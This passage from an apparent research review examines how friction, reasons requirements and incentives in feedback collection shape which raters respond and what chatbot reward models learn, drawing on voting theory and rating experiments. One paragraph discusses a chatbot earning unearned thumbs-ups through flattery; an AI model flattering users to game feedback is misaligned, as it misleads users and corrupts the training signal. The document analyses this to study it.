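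Training can also turn a slight bias into a rigid one. A single choice depends on many things, so a small bias against outsiders often doesn't change it. But an algorithm predicts the average choice for items of a certain kind, so if two films differ in its data only by the recommender's group, it ranks the own-group film first every time. A reward model could do the same with any small bias in hasty feedback, such as a preference for longer replies.

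Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. Its News Feed algorithm learns largely from scrolling, which users described as fairly automatic, while its People You May Know feature learns from the more deliberate decision to add a friend. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated interest in them would justify, and in India it did the same with posts by friends of another religion. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, and the film experiment is better evidence.

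Even that experiment is weaker evidence about delays than it seems. The registration for a larger online version of the experiment in *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes a plan to show rushed participants a clock counting down in milliseconds and to tell the others that they had plenty of time. Because this design adds time pressure, it can show that developers should avoid rushing people. But chatbot users aren't under a countdown, and forcing them to wait may not make them more deliberate. For convenience, Agan and colleagues call the slower choice the person's preference, but they accept that nobody can know for certain what someone truly prefers.

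### Reasons that point to something

Asking raters for a reason can make their ratings more reliable. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge how relevant web pages were to a search. Some only gave a rating, while others also had to copy a short passage from the page to support it. Across about 10,000 judgments, the ratings with a passage were more reliable, and after some practice, providing one took workers almost no extra time.

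It took so little time because the passage was part of the work. A worker who judged the page properly had already found it and only had to copy and paste, while one who was going to guess had to start reading. The passage also lets someone else check the rating, which workers presumably knew. (Workers on the platform choose their own tasks, so the requirement may also have put off some of the careless ones, and part of the improvement could be a selection effect.)

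Users can often support their feedback on a chatbot's answer by pointing to something specific in it, such as the wrong date for a tax deadline or the nuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy. The short justifications that NVIDIA's annotators wrote can be useful in the same way if they name something in the answer. A justification like "more helpful and better organized" is less useful because an annotator could write it about any answer, and an AI system can now write it for them.

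### Reasons for liking a jam

People can't identify the reasons for some of their judgments. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (average correlation 0.55), while those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with them (0.11).

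This shows that giving reasons changed the ratings, but not necessarily for the worse, because students are entitled to like a jam that experts don't. A related experiment with posters avoids this problem by asking participants how satisfied they were with their own choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let students take home either a reproduction of a painting by an artist such as Monet or a humorous poster with a caption. Only 5% of the students who chose without giving reasons took a humorous poster, compared with 36% of those who first explained what they liked and disliked about each one. When the researchers phoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

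Wilson and his colleagues think people often don't know why they like something, so when asked for reasons, they give whichever are easiest to put into words and then shift their opinion to match. For example, it is easier to say what is good about a joke than about a painting of water lilies. For chatbot replies, the easiest reasons to give may be that one is longer, has more examples or uses headings. If so, requiring a reason could push feedback toward long, heavily formatted answers, even among users who would have enjoyed a plainer answer more.

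Both experiments were small, but other studies have found similar effects. In 1999 Halberstadt and Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict the results of real games, and those who analyzed their reasons picked fewer winners. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognizing it later. When dozens of laboratories repeated that experiment in 2014, describing the face shortly before the test lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, while describing it 20 minutes earlier lowered them by only about 4. Recognizing a face isn't the same as having a preference, but this is good evidence that putting something into words can interfere with judging it.

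The basketball result also shows that giving reasons can hurt judgment even when there is a right answer, since games have winners. Giving reasons helps when people can put the deciding factor into words, as with the passage on a web page. It hurts when the judgment rests on an overall impression and the parts that are easy to name aren't the important ones.

A letter to a landlord can involve both kinds of judgment. Raters can easily check whether it gives the date the boiler broke, and asking for a reason should make them do so. Whether it sounds firm without being rude is more a matter of taste, like the jam. For tone, a developer might do better to ask for the reason after the rater has chosen, when it can no longer change the choice. The developer could easily test this by asking a random half of raters for a reason before they choose and the other half after, then checking whether the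 first group picks the longer answer more often.

### Making good feedback easier to write

Users have the same difficulty finding words when they correct a chatbot. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what stops them from giving useful feedback. One said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." Others found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong, or rephrased their request because that was less work.

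The researchers then built a chatbot that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel where the model asked questions to make a vague complaint specific. Twenty people each did one writing task with these tools and one with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. Since the same people used both systems, the comparison avoids the selection effects that changing a public feedback button would introduce.

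| Measure of users' feedback | ChatGPT | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clear and unambiguous | 78% | 85% (difference not significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The increase in length may be overstated, because the system sent each highlighted passage with its comment, and it is unclear whether the count includes those passages. The increase in specific feedback is more convincing. Participants said they could point to the sentence they meant without having to copy it out and describe the problem.

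The participants also worked harder. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of finding the right feedback was still on them, and one described both more mental effort and more control. On average, participants said the tools made feedback easier to give, but they didn't rate themselves as more productive or the finished text as better. Sharma and colleagues call this "productive friction." The tools made criticisms easier to express, and people seem to have put more effort into the criticisms themselves.

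Clarity hardly improved, which fits the jam study. A comment box helps someone who already knows that the second paragraph is wrong, but not someone who feels that the tone is off and can't say how. The panel that asks questions is meant for people in the second situation. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, similarly hope that algorithms could act as "thought partners" and help people work out what they want on reflection. But users may accept the first plausible description the model offers. If the model that asks the questions also learns from the answers, it may end up training on its own suggestions.

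All of this feedback also immediately improved the text the participant was writing. People may put less effort into a comment that is used only to train the next model.

### Teaching raters what to judge

Sometimes raters are careful and clear but answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using short clips of a car driving across a grid. Each move loses a point, each coin earns a point, and reaching the goal earns 50.

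Suppose one clip shows the car making three moves away from the goal and picking up two coins, for a total of −1, and another shows it making three moves straight toward the goal, for a total of −3. A rater who adds up the points in each clip will prefer the first. However, the first clip leaves the car six moves further from the goal, so it will finish four points behind, and a rater who asks which car made better decisions will prefer the second. Both ways of judging are reasonable, but training a reward model requires assuming that raters use one of them, and if they use the other, the model will learn the wrong rewards.

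The researchers tried three remedies: showing raters the totals that a given standard depends on, training them to judge by that standard, and only rewording the question. Showing the totals brought raters' choices close to either standard, but a developer could rarely do this because it requires knowing the correct scores. Training worked about as well. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had a clear effect only for some standards in some settings. When raters were trained on one task and asked to apply the method to a new one, they failed to follow one of the standards at all, perhaps because the work was too tiring.

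The coin problem comes up when people judge part of a long conversation, but not when they compare two single replies, which is how most chatbot feedback works today. Someone adding up how useful each message was may see a clarifying question as a wasted turn, while someone thinking about where the conversation is going may see it as the best move. Paid annotators with an hour of training might judge such questions better than the users whose thumbs-ups trained Meta's reward model to undervalue them.

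Training suits paid annotators because the developer can require it and their job is often to apply the developer's standard. It suits ordinary users less well because it could replace the preferences the developer wanted to learn with the developer's own. The driving game has fixed rules, so the researchers could change how people judged without changing what counted as good, but users asked about the tone of a letter have their own ideas of what is good.

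### Where the extra effort goes

The Mexican survey showed by accident that a form's design can distract people from the question. To check whether people were reading, Revilla and colleagues hid an instruction in a large grid where people had to pick five options in each of three columns. In the groups with no delay, 24% to 30% of people followed it. In the groups where the page appeared step by step, only 3% to 8% did. The next column appeared as soon as someone had picked one option, which made it seem that one was enough, so people moved on before they reached the instruction. The researchers blame the design of the grid, and they are surely right.

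Effort spent on the judgment is therefore different from effort spent on the form. Rereading an answer, checking a date or looking for the sentence that matters can change what a rater thinks. Waiting for a button, choosing from a menu of complaint categories or padding a comment to reach a minimum length mostly can't, because these steps give the rater nothing new to think about. They may still act as a costly signal, as the extra seconds for extreme ratings did in the ferry game, or they may drive people away.

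For an answer about taxes, a developer could show the official source next to the reply and let the user tap any figure that is wrong. This might take 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent checking the answer. For the tone of a letter, the developer could not ask for a reason at all, and instead ask the user the next day which draft they would send.

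## How a cost changes which raters respond

Friction can change a poll's result without changing anyone's mind, because it rarely deters the same share of supporters on each side from responding. Which side loses more responses depends on how much each side's supporters care and how much trouble responding is for them.

As in the signaling model, a rater responds if the intensity of their preference, v, is greater than their own cost of responding, c, measured in the same units.

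### Two populations with the same count

Suppose 1,000 users see the same two answers. 700 prefer A with an intensity of 1, and 300 prefer B with an intensity of 4. In a poll without friction, everyone responds and A wins 700 to 300.

Now suppose the developer adds friction, and the cost of responding is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among each side's supporters. One in ten of A's supporters has a cost below 1, so 70 of them respond. Four in ten of B's supporters have a cost below 4, so 120 of them respond. B wins by 120 to 70, the same ratio as the two sides' total intensities (1,200 to 700).

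The match isn't a coincidence. If N people have intensity v, and their costs range evenly from 0 to C, the number who respond is

N × v / C

which is their total intensity divided by C. Both sides have the same C here, so the ratio between them stays right. A plain button would then do what quadratic voting tries to do with a budget of credits.

In a less favorable case, all 1,000 users have an intensity of 2. A's supporters mostly use the chatbot on their phones between meetings, and their costs range from 0 to 20. B's supporters mostly use it at home in the evening, and their costs range from 0 to 5. One in ten of A's supporters responds, compared with two in five of B's.

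| | Supporters | Intensity | Range of costs | Responses | Total intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable case, A | 700 | 1 | 0 to 10 | 70 | 700 |
| Favorable case, B | 300 | 4 | 0 to 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Unfavorable case, A | 700 | 2 | 0 to 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| Unfavorable case, B | 300 | 2 | 0 to 5 | 120 | 600 |

B again wins by 120 to 70, although A now has more supporters and more than twice the total intensity. The developer sees the same two numbers in both cases, and collecting more responses would only reproduce the same ratio. To tell strong preferences from low costs, it needs other information, such as a separate measure of the cost of responding.

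Economists who study elections have the same problem. In *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe (2019) point out that people who care a lot but find voting burdensome can behave just like people who care little and find it easy. They used a statistical model to separate the two in county results from the 2004 US presidential election, and estimated that 55.7% of people who preferred the Democrats voted, compared with 64.5% of those who preferred the Republicans. At those rates, the Democrats would lose by about 46% to 54% in an evenly divided electorate.

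Part of the difference came from the cost of voting, which was higher for young, low-income and minority voters, who also leaned Democratic. In the model, removing that cost raises the Democrats' share of the two-party vote by about 3.7 percentage points, enough to win the most electoral votes. But people with stronger preferences were also more likely to vote, so turnout reflected both strength of preference and cost. There is no obvious reason why feedback on a chatbot would reflect only one of them.

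### How the costs vary

Even when both sides face the same costs, the count can be misleading.

With too little friction, everyone with a strong preference responds, so the number of responses can't reflect how strong those preferences are. If costs in the favorable case ranged only from 0 to 2, all 300 of B's supporters would respond, along with 350 of A's, and A would win even though B has the greater total intensity. The ratio of responses matches the ratio of total intensity only if the highest cost is at least 4.

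Friction that adds the same amount to everyone's cost has the opposite fault. Suppose A's 700 supporters have an intensity of 2 and B's 300 still have 4, so A has the greater total, 1,400 to 1,200. With costs from 0 to 10, A wins by 140 responses to 120. If an extra step adds 1 to everyone's cost, so that costs range from 1 to 11, B wins by 90 to 70. The step halves A's responses but cuts B's by only a quarter, because the added cost is larger relative to a mild preference than to a strong one.

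The effect of a longer delay depends on whether some users don't mind waiting at all. If some don't, it widens the range of inconvenience across users without changing the ratio. If even the most patient user minds a little, it gives strong preferences too much weight.

At the extreme, the cost is identical for everyone. In *When Costly Voting is Beneficial*, Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018) compared identical costs with randomly varying ones, keeping turnout the same. With identical costs, the people who vote care more on average, and the winning option is worth more. But their model assumes that strength of preference has the same distribution on both sides. When the distributions differ, the side that cares less in total can win, as in the earlier recipe example when responding took 20 seconds. An identical cost is therefore a good way to find people who care a lot, perhaps to interview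 them, but a poor way to measure how much two different groups care in total.

### Why turnout can follow total welfare

In large elections, something like the favorable case can arise without anybody choosing the costs. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, consider an electorate in which 51% slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B, so that B would bring the greater total benefit. A wins if everyone has to vote, but B wins if voting is voluntary and takes some effort. B also wins the voluntary vote when 90% prefer A, as long as the other 10% care more than nine times as much.

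In this model people vote only to affect the result. A single vote does that only when it breaks a tie or creates one. If P is the chance of this, a person votes if

v × P > c.

As the electorate grows, P gets smaller, and soon only people with costs close to zero vote. Within such a narrow range, costs are spread almost evenly whatever the overall distribution, just as a short enough piece of a curve looks straight. The share of people who vote is then proportional to v, as in the favorable case.

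P also differs between the two sides. An extra vote is more likely to matter to the side that is behind, so its supporters have more reason to turn out. This "underdog effect" narrows the expected margin but can't reverse it. Suppose B's supporters had the greater total intensity but were expected to cast fewer votes than A's. Each vote for B would then be more likely to be decisive, and because B's supporters also have more at stake in total, they would cast more votes than A's, which contradicts the assumption. Krishna and Morgan prove that as the electorate grows, the probability that the side with the greater total intensity wins approaches 1.

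The margin of victory is a less reliable guide to total intensity than which side wins. When voters are unsure of the size of each side, the ratio of votes approaches the square root of the ratio of total intensities. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the two sides are equal in size on average, and B's supporters care four times as much as A's but are only twice as likely to vote. If the total intensities were 700 for A and 1,200 for B, B would have 63% of the total intensity but get 57% of the votes.

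The margin also matters for a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 63% corresponds to a gap of 0.54 in the scores and 57% to a gap of 0.27, exactly half. If every gap were halved, the answers would keep their order. But if the developer combined these votes with paid annotators' choices, whose gaps are not halved, the voters' preferences would look weaker than they are.

The result also depends on using a simple majority. Suppose a company replaces its current model only if the new one gets two-thirds of the votes. In Krishna and Morgan's voting model, this rule gives the current model's supporters four times the weight. The threshold alone doubles their weight, and more of them vote because their votes are more likely to be decisive.

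### Which assumptions hold for feedback

The result holds only if people's voting costs are unrelated to which side they are on or how much they care, some people have costs close to zero, and everyone votes only for the chance of being decisive. The published version of the paper (2015) sets out conditions on how preferences, costs and the size of the electorate can vary, and shows that the side with the smaller total can win when those conditions aren't met.

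Giving feedback plausibly takes almost no effort with a thumbs button, but that is less plausible when raters must log in or give a reason. How burdensome raters find these steps is very likely related to their preferences. For example, people who use a chatbot at work probably want different answers from people who use it for company, and they have less time to give feedback.

The assumption about being decisive fits ratings worst. A rating doesn't decide a tie, and as we saw, its expected benefit to the rater is too small to justify even a tap. The assumption fits elections only slightly better. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) cites estimates that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance of deciding a state legislative race. The paper concludes that most people vote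 for other reasons, such as duty or the satisfaction of taking part.

Krishna and Morgan's result no longer holds if people get even a little satisfaction from voting itself. Their voters are the few people with costs close to zero. That satisfaction leads many more people with costs near zero to vote, whether or not they could be decisive. The chance of being decisive then falls so far that it motivates hardly anyone to vote.

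Kaplow and Kominers therefore leave that chance out. In their model, a person votes if the direct benefit of voting, D, is greater than its cost, C. If neither D nor C is related to people's preferences, those who vote are representative of everyone, however few they are. If friction left 10% of the 1,000 users responding, the result would be 70 to 30 for A, the same proportions as in the free poll, and the greater intensity of B's supporters would have no effect.

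If nothing restricts how D and C relate to preferences, a population with any mix of views can produce voters with any other mix.

Something like Krishna and Morgan's result holds again if D rises with preference intensity. The favorable case implicitly assumed this, since its raters responded whenever they cared enough. The case for using friction to measure intensity therefore depends on people wanting to speak up more when the answer matters more to them. But raters with an expressive motive can have a high D and very little at stake.

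Kaplow and Kominers also show that a lower response rate isn't always a bad sign. As D and C become more random, voters become more representative and turnout moves toward 50%. If turnout started at 80%, it would fall as the sample became more representative. But most feedback channels start far below 50%, so this result is little reassurance to a developer whose response rate falls from 1% to 0.3%.

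Some people respond whatever the cost, and this can make a moderate level of friction worse than a low or high one. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) examines a vote in which everyone cares equally, some people always vote, and the rest vote only if their vote might decide the result. When voting costs almost nothing, everyone votes and the majority wins. When it costs a lot, only the people who always vote do so, and the majority still wins. At a moderate cost, the underdog effect can raise the minority's turnout just enough to give both sides an equal chance of winning.

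Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer A and 400 prefer B, and a tenth of each group always votes, which gives A 60 certain votes and B 40. If voting costs about 3% of what winning is worth, the others can settle into a pattern where each side expects 100 votes. In this pattern, about 7% of A's remaining supporters vote, compared with 17% of B's. Neither group has a reason to change, because at 100 expected votes each, the chance of casting the deciding vote is just high enough for the expected benefit of voting to equal its cost.

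This could happen when a firm's staff vote on how their shared assistant should behave. It is less likely with a public chatbot, where nobody expects their own response to decide the outcome. The risk there is that when friction is high, the people who still respond probably include many motivated raters, who are sincere but have an unusually strong stake or feeling. Gersbach and colleagues assume that people who always vote are no more likely than others to favor either side, but there is no reason to expect motivated raters to share the majority's view.

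Questions of fact are an easier case. In *Voluntary voting*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) consider voters who all want the same thing but have different information. For these voters, voluntary voting does better than compulsory voting, even when voting is costly, and the correct option wins if the electorate is large enough. The proof also assumes that people vote because their vote might decide the outcome. Still, if the question is whether a chatbot gave the right tax deadline, a developer has little need to hear from everyone and no need to compare how strongly people feel.

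### Whether strong preferences should count for more

The standard so far has been that a result is right if it matches the total intensity on each side. Many people would reject it. In the favorable case, 70% of users prefer A, and they might reasonably object to a method designed to make them lose.

The argument for counting the intensity of preferences is that a vote that ignores it can do a lot of harm for very little benefit. If 700 people slightly prefer a recipe that would make the other 300 ill, the 700 shouldn't get their way. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, call the general problem the tyranny of the majority. They say traditional remedies, such as supermajority rules and rights that judges protect, have caused gridlock or corruption, and propose quadratic voting instead.

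A rule can take the intensity of people's preferences into account and still treat everyone the same. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) studied rules for choosing between two options that ignore who reported which preference. With two people, a majority vote always gives the highest expected welfare. With three or more, a rule that takes intensity into account does better in some situations than any rule that doesn't.

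Using friction to bring this about can still leave people worse off overall, if the friction costs more than the better option adds. In an example from Chakravarty and colleagues, one person would gain 20 from option A, and two others would gain 6 each from option B. In a free vote B wins, for a total gain of 12. If voting costs 6, the two stay away and A wins, for a gain of 20 − 6 = 14. But if B were worth 9 to each of the two, voting would have to cost at least 4.5 to keep them away. A's win would then yield at most 15.5, less than the 18 from B winning a free vote.

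The argument for giving raters an equal say starts from the difficulty of comparing people. Nobody can observe whether one user's 4 means the same as another's, and responses to friction also depend on how much time and money people have. In 2016, Britain's Labour Party raised the price of voting in its leadership contest from £3 to £25. Chakravarty and colleagues mention a prediction that this would put off less passionate centrists. The higher price would also have put off passionate members who didn't have £25 to spare.

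There is also a moral objection, which would remain even if we could measure intensity perfectly. Some people feel strongly about things that are mainly other people's business. Suppose 300 users badly want a chatbot to refuse all questions about contraception, and 700 would find this a minor inconvenience. Adding up intensity could give the 300 their way. A supporter of equal votes can say that the 300 are entitled to their opinion, but that being more upset doesn't entitle them to more influence over what everyone else can ask. (An equal vote wouldn't protect the 700 if they were the minority, so both sides of this dispute may want some questions kept out of the poll.)

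Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Having Enough of a Say*, question whether equality is the right ideal. People have equal power if everyone has one vote, but also if nobody has any, and the first arrangement is clearly better. They argue that everyone should have enough of a say, rather than an equal one. On this view, giving extra weight to strong preferences might be acceptable, as long as it doesn't leave anyone with too little say. Friction could easily do so, because someone who can never spare the time to respond has no say.

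Quadratic voting with free credits and Whitfill and Slocum's rescaled dollar amounts fall between the two. Both reflect what each person cares about most while giving everyone about the same overall influence. This seems the most defensible choice for a shared model, because it protects a minority on the questions that matter most to it, and no one gains influence by being richer or angrier about everything.

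The developer often doesn't need to choose a side, because the chatbot can behave differently for different people. It can give one recipe to users with a nut allergy and another to everyone else. The dispute matters most for behavior that has to be the same for everyone, such as which requests the chatbot refuses.

In the unfavorable case, B won only because its supporters had more time. A should have won whether everyone has an equal say or strong preferences count for more, because it had both more supporters and more total intensity.

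## Evidence on who stops giving feedback

Friction may leave a developer with the raters who care most or with those who have the most time, and we can't tell which from theory alone. The most useful evidence comes from studies outside AI of who stays away when it becomes harder or easier to rate a seller, edit a wiki or apply for a welfare payment.

### Silence about ordinary experiences

*Why do people rate?* (Lafky, 2014) studied ratings in a small artificial market. An earlier version, in the dissertation *Three Essays on Online Ratings and Auction Theory* (Lafky, 2010), gives the full design. The players were 200 students in groups of five. In each round, two players acted as sellers and chose a quality from 0 to 10, where higher quality earned buyers more and sellers less. A first buyer picked a seller without knowing the quality, then learned it and could leave a rating. Two later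 buyers saw any rating before choosing a seller. Rating was free in some sessions and cost 25 cents in others. Players earned about $11 each for the whole session.

First buyers left a rating 89% of the time when rating was free and 36% of the time when it cost 25 cents. The drop was steepest for middling quality, so most of the remaining ratings were about very good or very bad sellers.

Lafky's model explains why. Without a rating, the later buyers choose at random, so a rating helps them only if one seller is better than the other. Let q be the quality the first buyer got and q′ the quality they expect from the other seller. Each point of quality is worth 92 cents to a buyer, and the rating spares each of the two later buyers a 50% chance of choosing wrongly. If the first buyer values a dollar for someone else at β dollars, they pay for the rating when

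β × 0.92 × |q − q′| > 0.25.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the buyer expects 3.4 from the other seller. The buyer then rates only if the gap is more than 2.7, so they leave no rating for any quality from 1 to 6. If rating cost 50 cents, the gap would have to be more than 5.4. This buyer would then never leave a bad rating, because even a quality of 0 is only 3.4 points below what they expect.

For a chatbot whose answers are usually good, friction would have the opposite effect. If users expect an 8, no answer can be 2.7 points better, so even the 25-cent cost would stop all praise. Users would still complain about an answer that scored 5 or less.

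Friction could also remove people with weak preferences from side-by-side comparisons. Suppose 40 of 100 users see a clear difference between two answers and prefer A by 30 to 10, while the other 60 see hardly any difference and prefer A by 32 to 28. If everyone votes, A gets 62% and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.49. If friction removes the 60, A gets 75% and the learned gap rises to 1.10.

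Lafky also tested whether raters wanted to help later buyers or to reward or punish sellers. In some rounds the sellers' pay was fixed, so a rating could affect only later buyers. In others the later buyers' pay was fixed, so a rating could affect only the seller. When rating cost money, an estimated 27% of players would never pay to help buyers, compared with 54% who would never pay to affect a seller. Each player was the first buyer only about four times, so these estimates are based on very few decisions per person. Still, they suggest that "help improve answers for other people" may be a better request than "tell us how we did."

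People's tendency not to rate ordinary experiences will probably carry over to AI better than Lafky's percentages will. Lafky's raters knew that two people were about to act on their feedback, while a chatbot user has almost no influence on the next model. The students also all wanted high quality, so no differences in taste were lost when some of them didn't rate.

### Who answers when someone pays

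Field experiments have mostly made rating more attractive and looked at who started rating as a result. These are roughly the people who normally don't rate because of the hassle.

From 2014 to 2016, Airbnb tested a $25 coupon on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews yet (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021, *More Reviews May Not Help*). Guests who hadn't reviewed their stay after about nine days got an email reminder, and for a random half of the listings, the email also offered the coupon. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41.

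That small drop understates how different the extra reviewers were, because about two-thirds of the reviewers in the coupon group would have left a review anyway. If the coupon didn't change what those people wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, with roughly 49% giving five stars, 36% four and 15% three or fewer. The guests who needed a coupon to leave a review were mostly satisfied but not delighted, which fits Lafky's result.

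The unhappiest guests don't fit it. Even with the coupon, 63% of guests wrote nothing, and their trips were more expensive and more likely to have led to a customer service complaint. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) estimates that eBay buyers are also less inclined to leave a rating after a bad transaction than after a good one, perhaps because they fear retaliation or dislike speaking badly of someone. Chatbot users have less reason to hold back for either reason. But a disappointed user can also close the window without leaving a rating, and a developer that sees only ratings wouldn't know the user was disappointed.

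Airbnb's extra reviews did little good. Each one brought a listing about 9% more bookings over the next 120 days, but for shorter stays, so the number of nights sold hardly changed. Later guests at these listings complained just as often and used Airbnb slightly less afterwards. This was partly because Airbnb showed star ratings only once a listing had three ratings, and rounded the average to the nearest half star. Rounding hid most of the difference between the extra reviewers' ratings and everyone else's. An AI developer could lose the benefit of a more representative sample in the same way, for example by reducing detailed ratings to thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

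Employer reviews show the same loss of moderate opinions. Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?* summarizes a study by Ioana Marinescu and colleagues of more than 188,000 reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers. Visitors could read three pieces of content before the site asked them to contribute something, such as a review, in return for more. Unprompted reviewers were 1 percentage point more likely to give one star, and 4 points more likely to give five, than people who wrote because of this request. These differences changed some industry rankings, with consulting ahead of advertising and marketing among prompted reviewers but behind it among unprompted ones.

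Glassdoor didn't prompt people at random, so the researchers also ran experiments on Mechanical Turk. Some workers could decline to rate their employer and still get paid, while others had to give a rating or lose the money. Those who volunteered a rating scored their employers just over half a star lower than those who had to give one to get paid. On Glassdoor, volunteers were instead more extreme in both directions, with a larger excess of five-star reviews, so a developer can't assume that the same correction works in every channel.

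Raising the payment by 75% brought in considerably more reviews, but raising it by 25% didn't. Telling people that their opinion would help others also brought in more reviews, though not as many as the 75% raise.

### Paying for ratings without buying them

Payment can also change what people write. Lafky and Wilson tested this with 176 people in *Experimenting with Incentives for Information Transmission*. Each sender drew a ball from one of two urns, which stood for competing products, and could then send a rating from 1 to 5 to a reader. The reader then chose one of the urns or a safe alternative. Sending a rating usually cost the sender money, up to $2.50. In three of the four versions, the sender could earn $2 for sending one.

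| Who paid the sender | Ratings sent | Dishonest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37% | 7% |
| The reader, for opening the rating | 61% | 4% |
| The marketplace, if the reader bought either product | 63% | 10% |
| The producer, if the reader bought its product | 49% | 25% |

(The last column covers the second half of the experiment, when people knew the game. A rating was dishonest if it was high after a bad draw, low after a good one, or about the urn the sender hadn't tried.)

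The payments increased the number of ratings in every version, and most ratings stayed honest even when the producer paid. Lying became common only when the sender earned money from a particular choice. A chatbot company that gives users ten free messages for any rating, good or bad, is closest to the version where the reader paid. But Lafky and Wilson also gave senders a tenth of whatever the reader earned, so senders gained a little by rating honestly. Chatbot users would get no such reward for honesty, and some would tap at random to collect the messages.

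Senders rated good draws more often than average ones, and bad draws about as often as average ones. When nobody paid, they rated 42% of good draws and 34% of both average and bad ones. Lafky's U shape therefore doesn't always appear, even in the laboratory.

In 2015 Cabral and Li reported that offering eBay buyers $1 for a rating reduced negative ratings by 22%. Fradkin and Holtz point out that when the offer comes from the seller, buyers may return the favor with a kinder rating. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper, treats the same result as evidence of the effect of making rating easier. In its model, a low-quality newcomer can cut its price so that buyers feel they got a bargain and rate it well. The easier it is to rate, the more good ratings each discount brings, so the newcomer discounts more and ratings reveal less about quality. The paper warns that changes such as Amazon's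 switch from written reviews to one-click ratings could backfire in this way.

Flattery resembles a discount, since it can earn a chatbot a thumbs-up that the answer itself didn't deserve. But friction would be a weaker remedy for flattery than for discounts. In the model, a newcomer gains less from discounts when fewer buyers leave ratings, whereas a reward model learns which replies earn more approval than others, and developers can rescale rare signals, as Meta did with hearts. If friction removed half the thumbs-ups for flattery and half for everything else, the chatbot would gain just as much from flattery.

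### When the missing raters matter

Missing ratings do limited damage if everyone wants the same thing. Hui and colleagues fitted a model to data on new eBay sellers and estimated that after 25 sales, which bring about 17 ratings, buyers could tell a good seller from a bad one with more than 95% accuracy. This holds even though bad experiences go unrated more often, because buyers who know about the bias can allow for it. However, the model includes only two kinds of seller, and some of its key numbers come from a survey of online shoppers.

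In an online experiment reported in *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) found that ratings raised consumers' earnings when all consumers ranked the products the same way. When a product's value depended on the type of consumer, overall ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money toward whichever type the early ratings happened to favor.

A question about a tax deadline is like the first market, because a developer could tolerate losing most of its raters as long as those who remained could recognize the right answer. A question about how warm a chatbot should sound is like the second. If one kind of user left early, the model could shift toward what everyone else prefers, and the remaining users would keep rating it well.

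### Wikis that began to require accounts

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied one of the simplest kinds of friction, a login. They examined 136 wikis on the hosting site Wikia that had let people edit without an account and then suddenly required one. They compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's own trend. They counted an edit as bad if another user completely undid it.

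| Per week, in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement reduced the share of bad edits from about 7% to about 2%. But the typical wiki lost 208 good edits a week along with 34 bad ones, or about six good edits for every bad one. The number of words that survived later revisions fell by 44%.

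Some of the lost good edits may have been repairs that were no longer needed. Undoing vandalism counts as an edit, so 34 fewer bad edits could mean up to 34 fewer repairs. Even after subtracting those repairs, the wikis lost about five good edits for every bad one. Administrators also chose when to make the change. If they tended to act during a wave of vandalism, some of the drop in bad edits would have happened anyway.

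More surprisingly, people who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer good edits. Hill and Shaw think contributions from strangers prompt regular editors to respond, for example by expanding a paragraph that a stranger started. Thumbs ratings don't prompt other users in this way, because users don't see one another's ratings.

The results varied a lot between wikis. Good edits fell on 86 of them and rose on 50, and more wikis lost new editors than gained them, even though the average went up.

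A good wiki edit improves an article by itself, while a rating is useful mainly as part of a sample. If a login removed a third of a chatbot's sincere ratings evenly across all kinds of users, the developer would only have to wait a little longer to collect enough. The wiki data show that a login deters many sincere contributors, but not whether they differ from those who stay. Logins can also help keep one person from voting many times.

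### Applying for benefits

Governments have long used inconvenience to decide who gets help, on the theory that only people who need the money will take the trouble to claim it. Economists call these obstacles ordeals. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages, using a program that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half of the villages, officials listed households, visited them and enrolled those who passed a test based on their possessions. In the other half, households had to travel a few kilometers and wait in line to take the same test.

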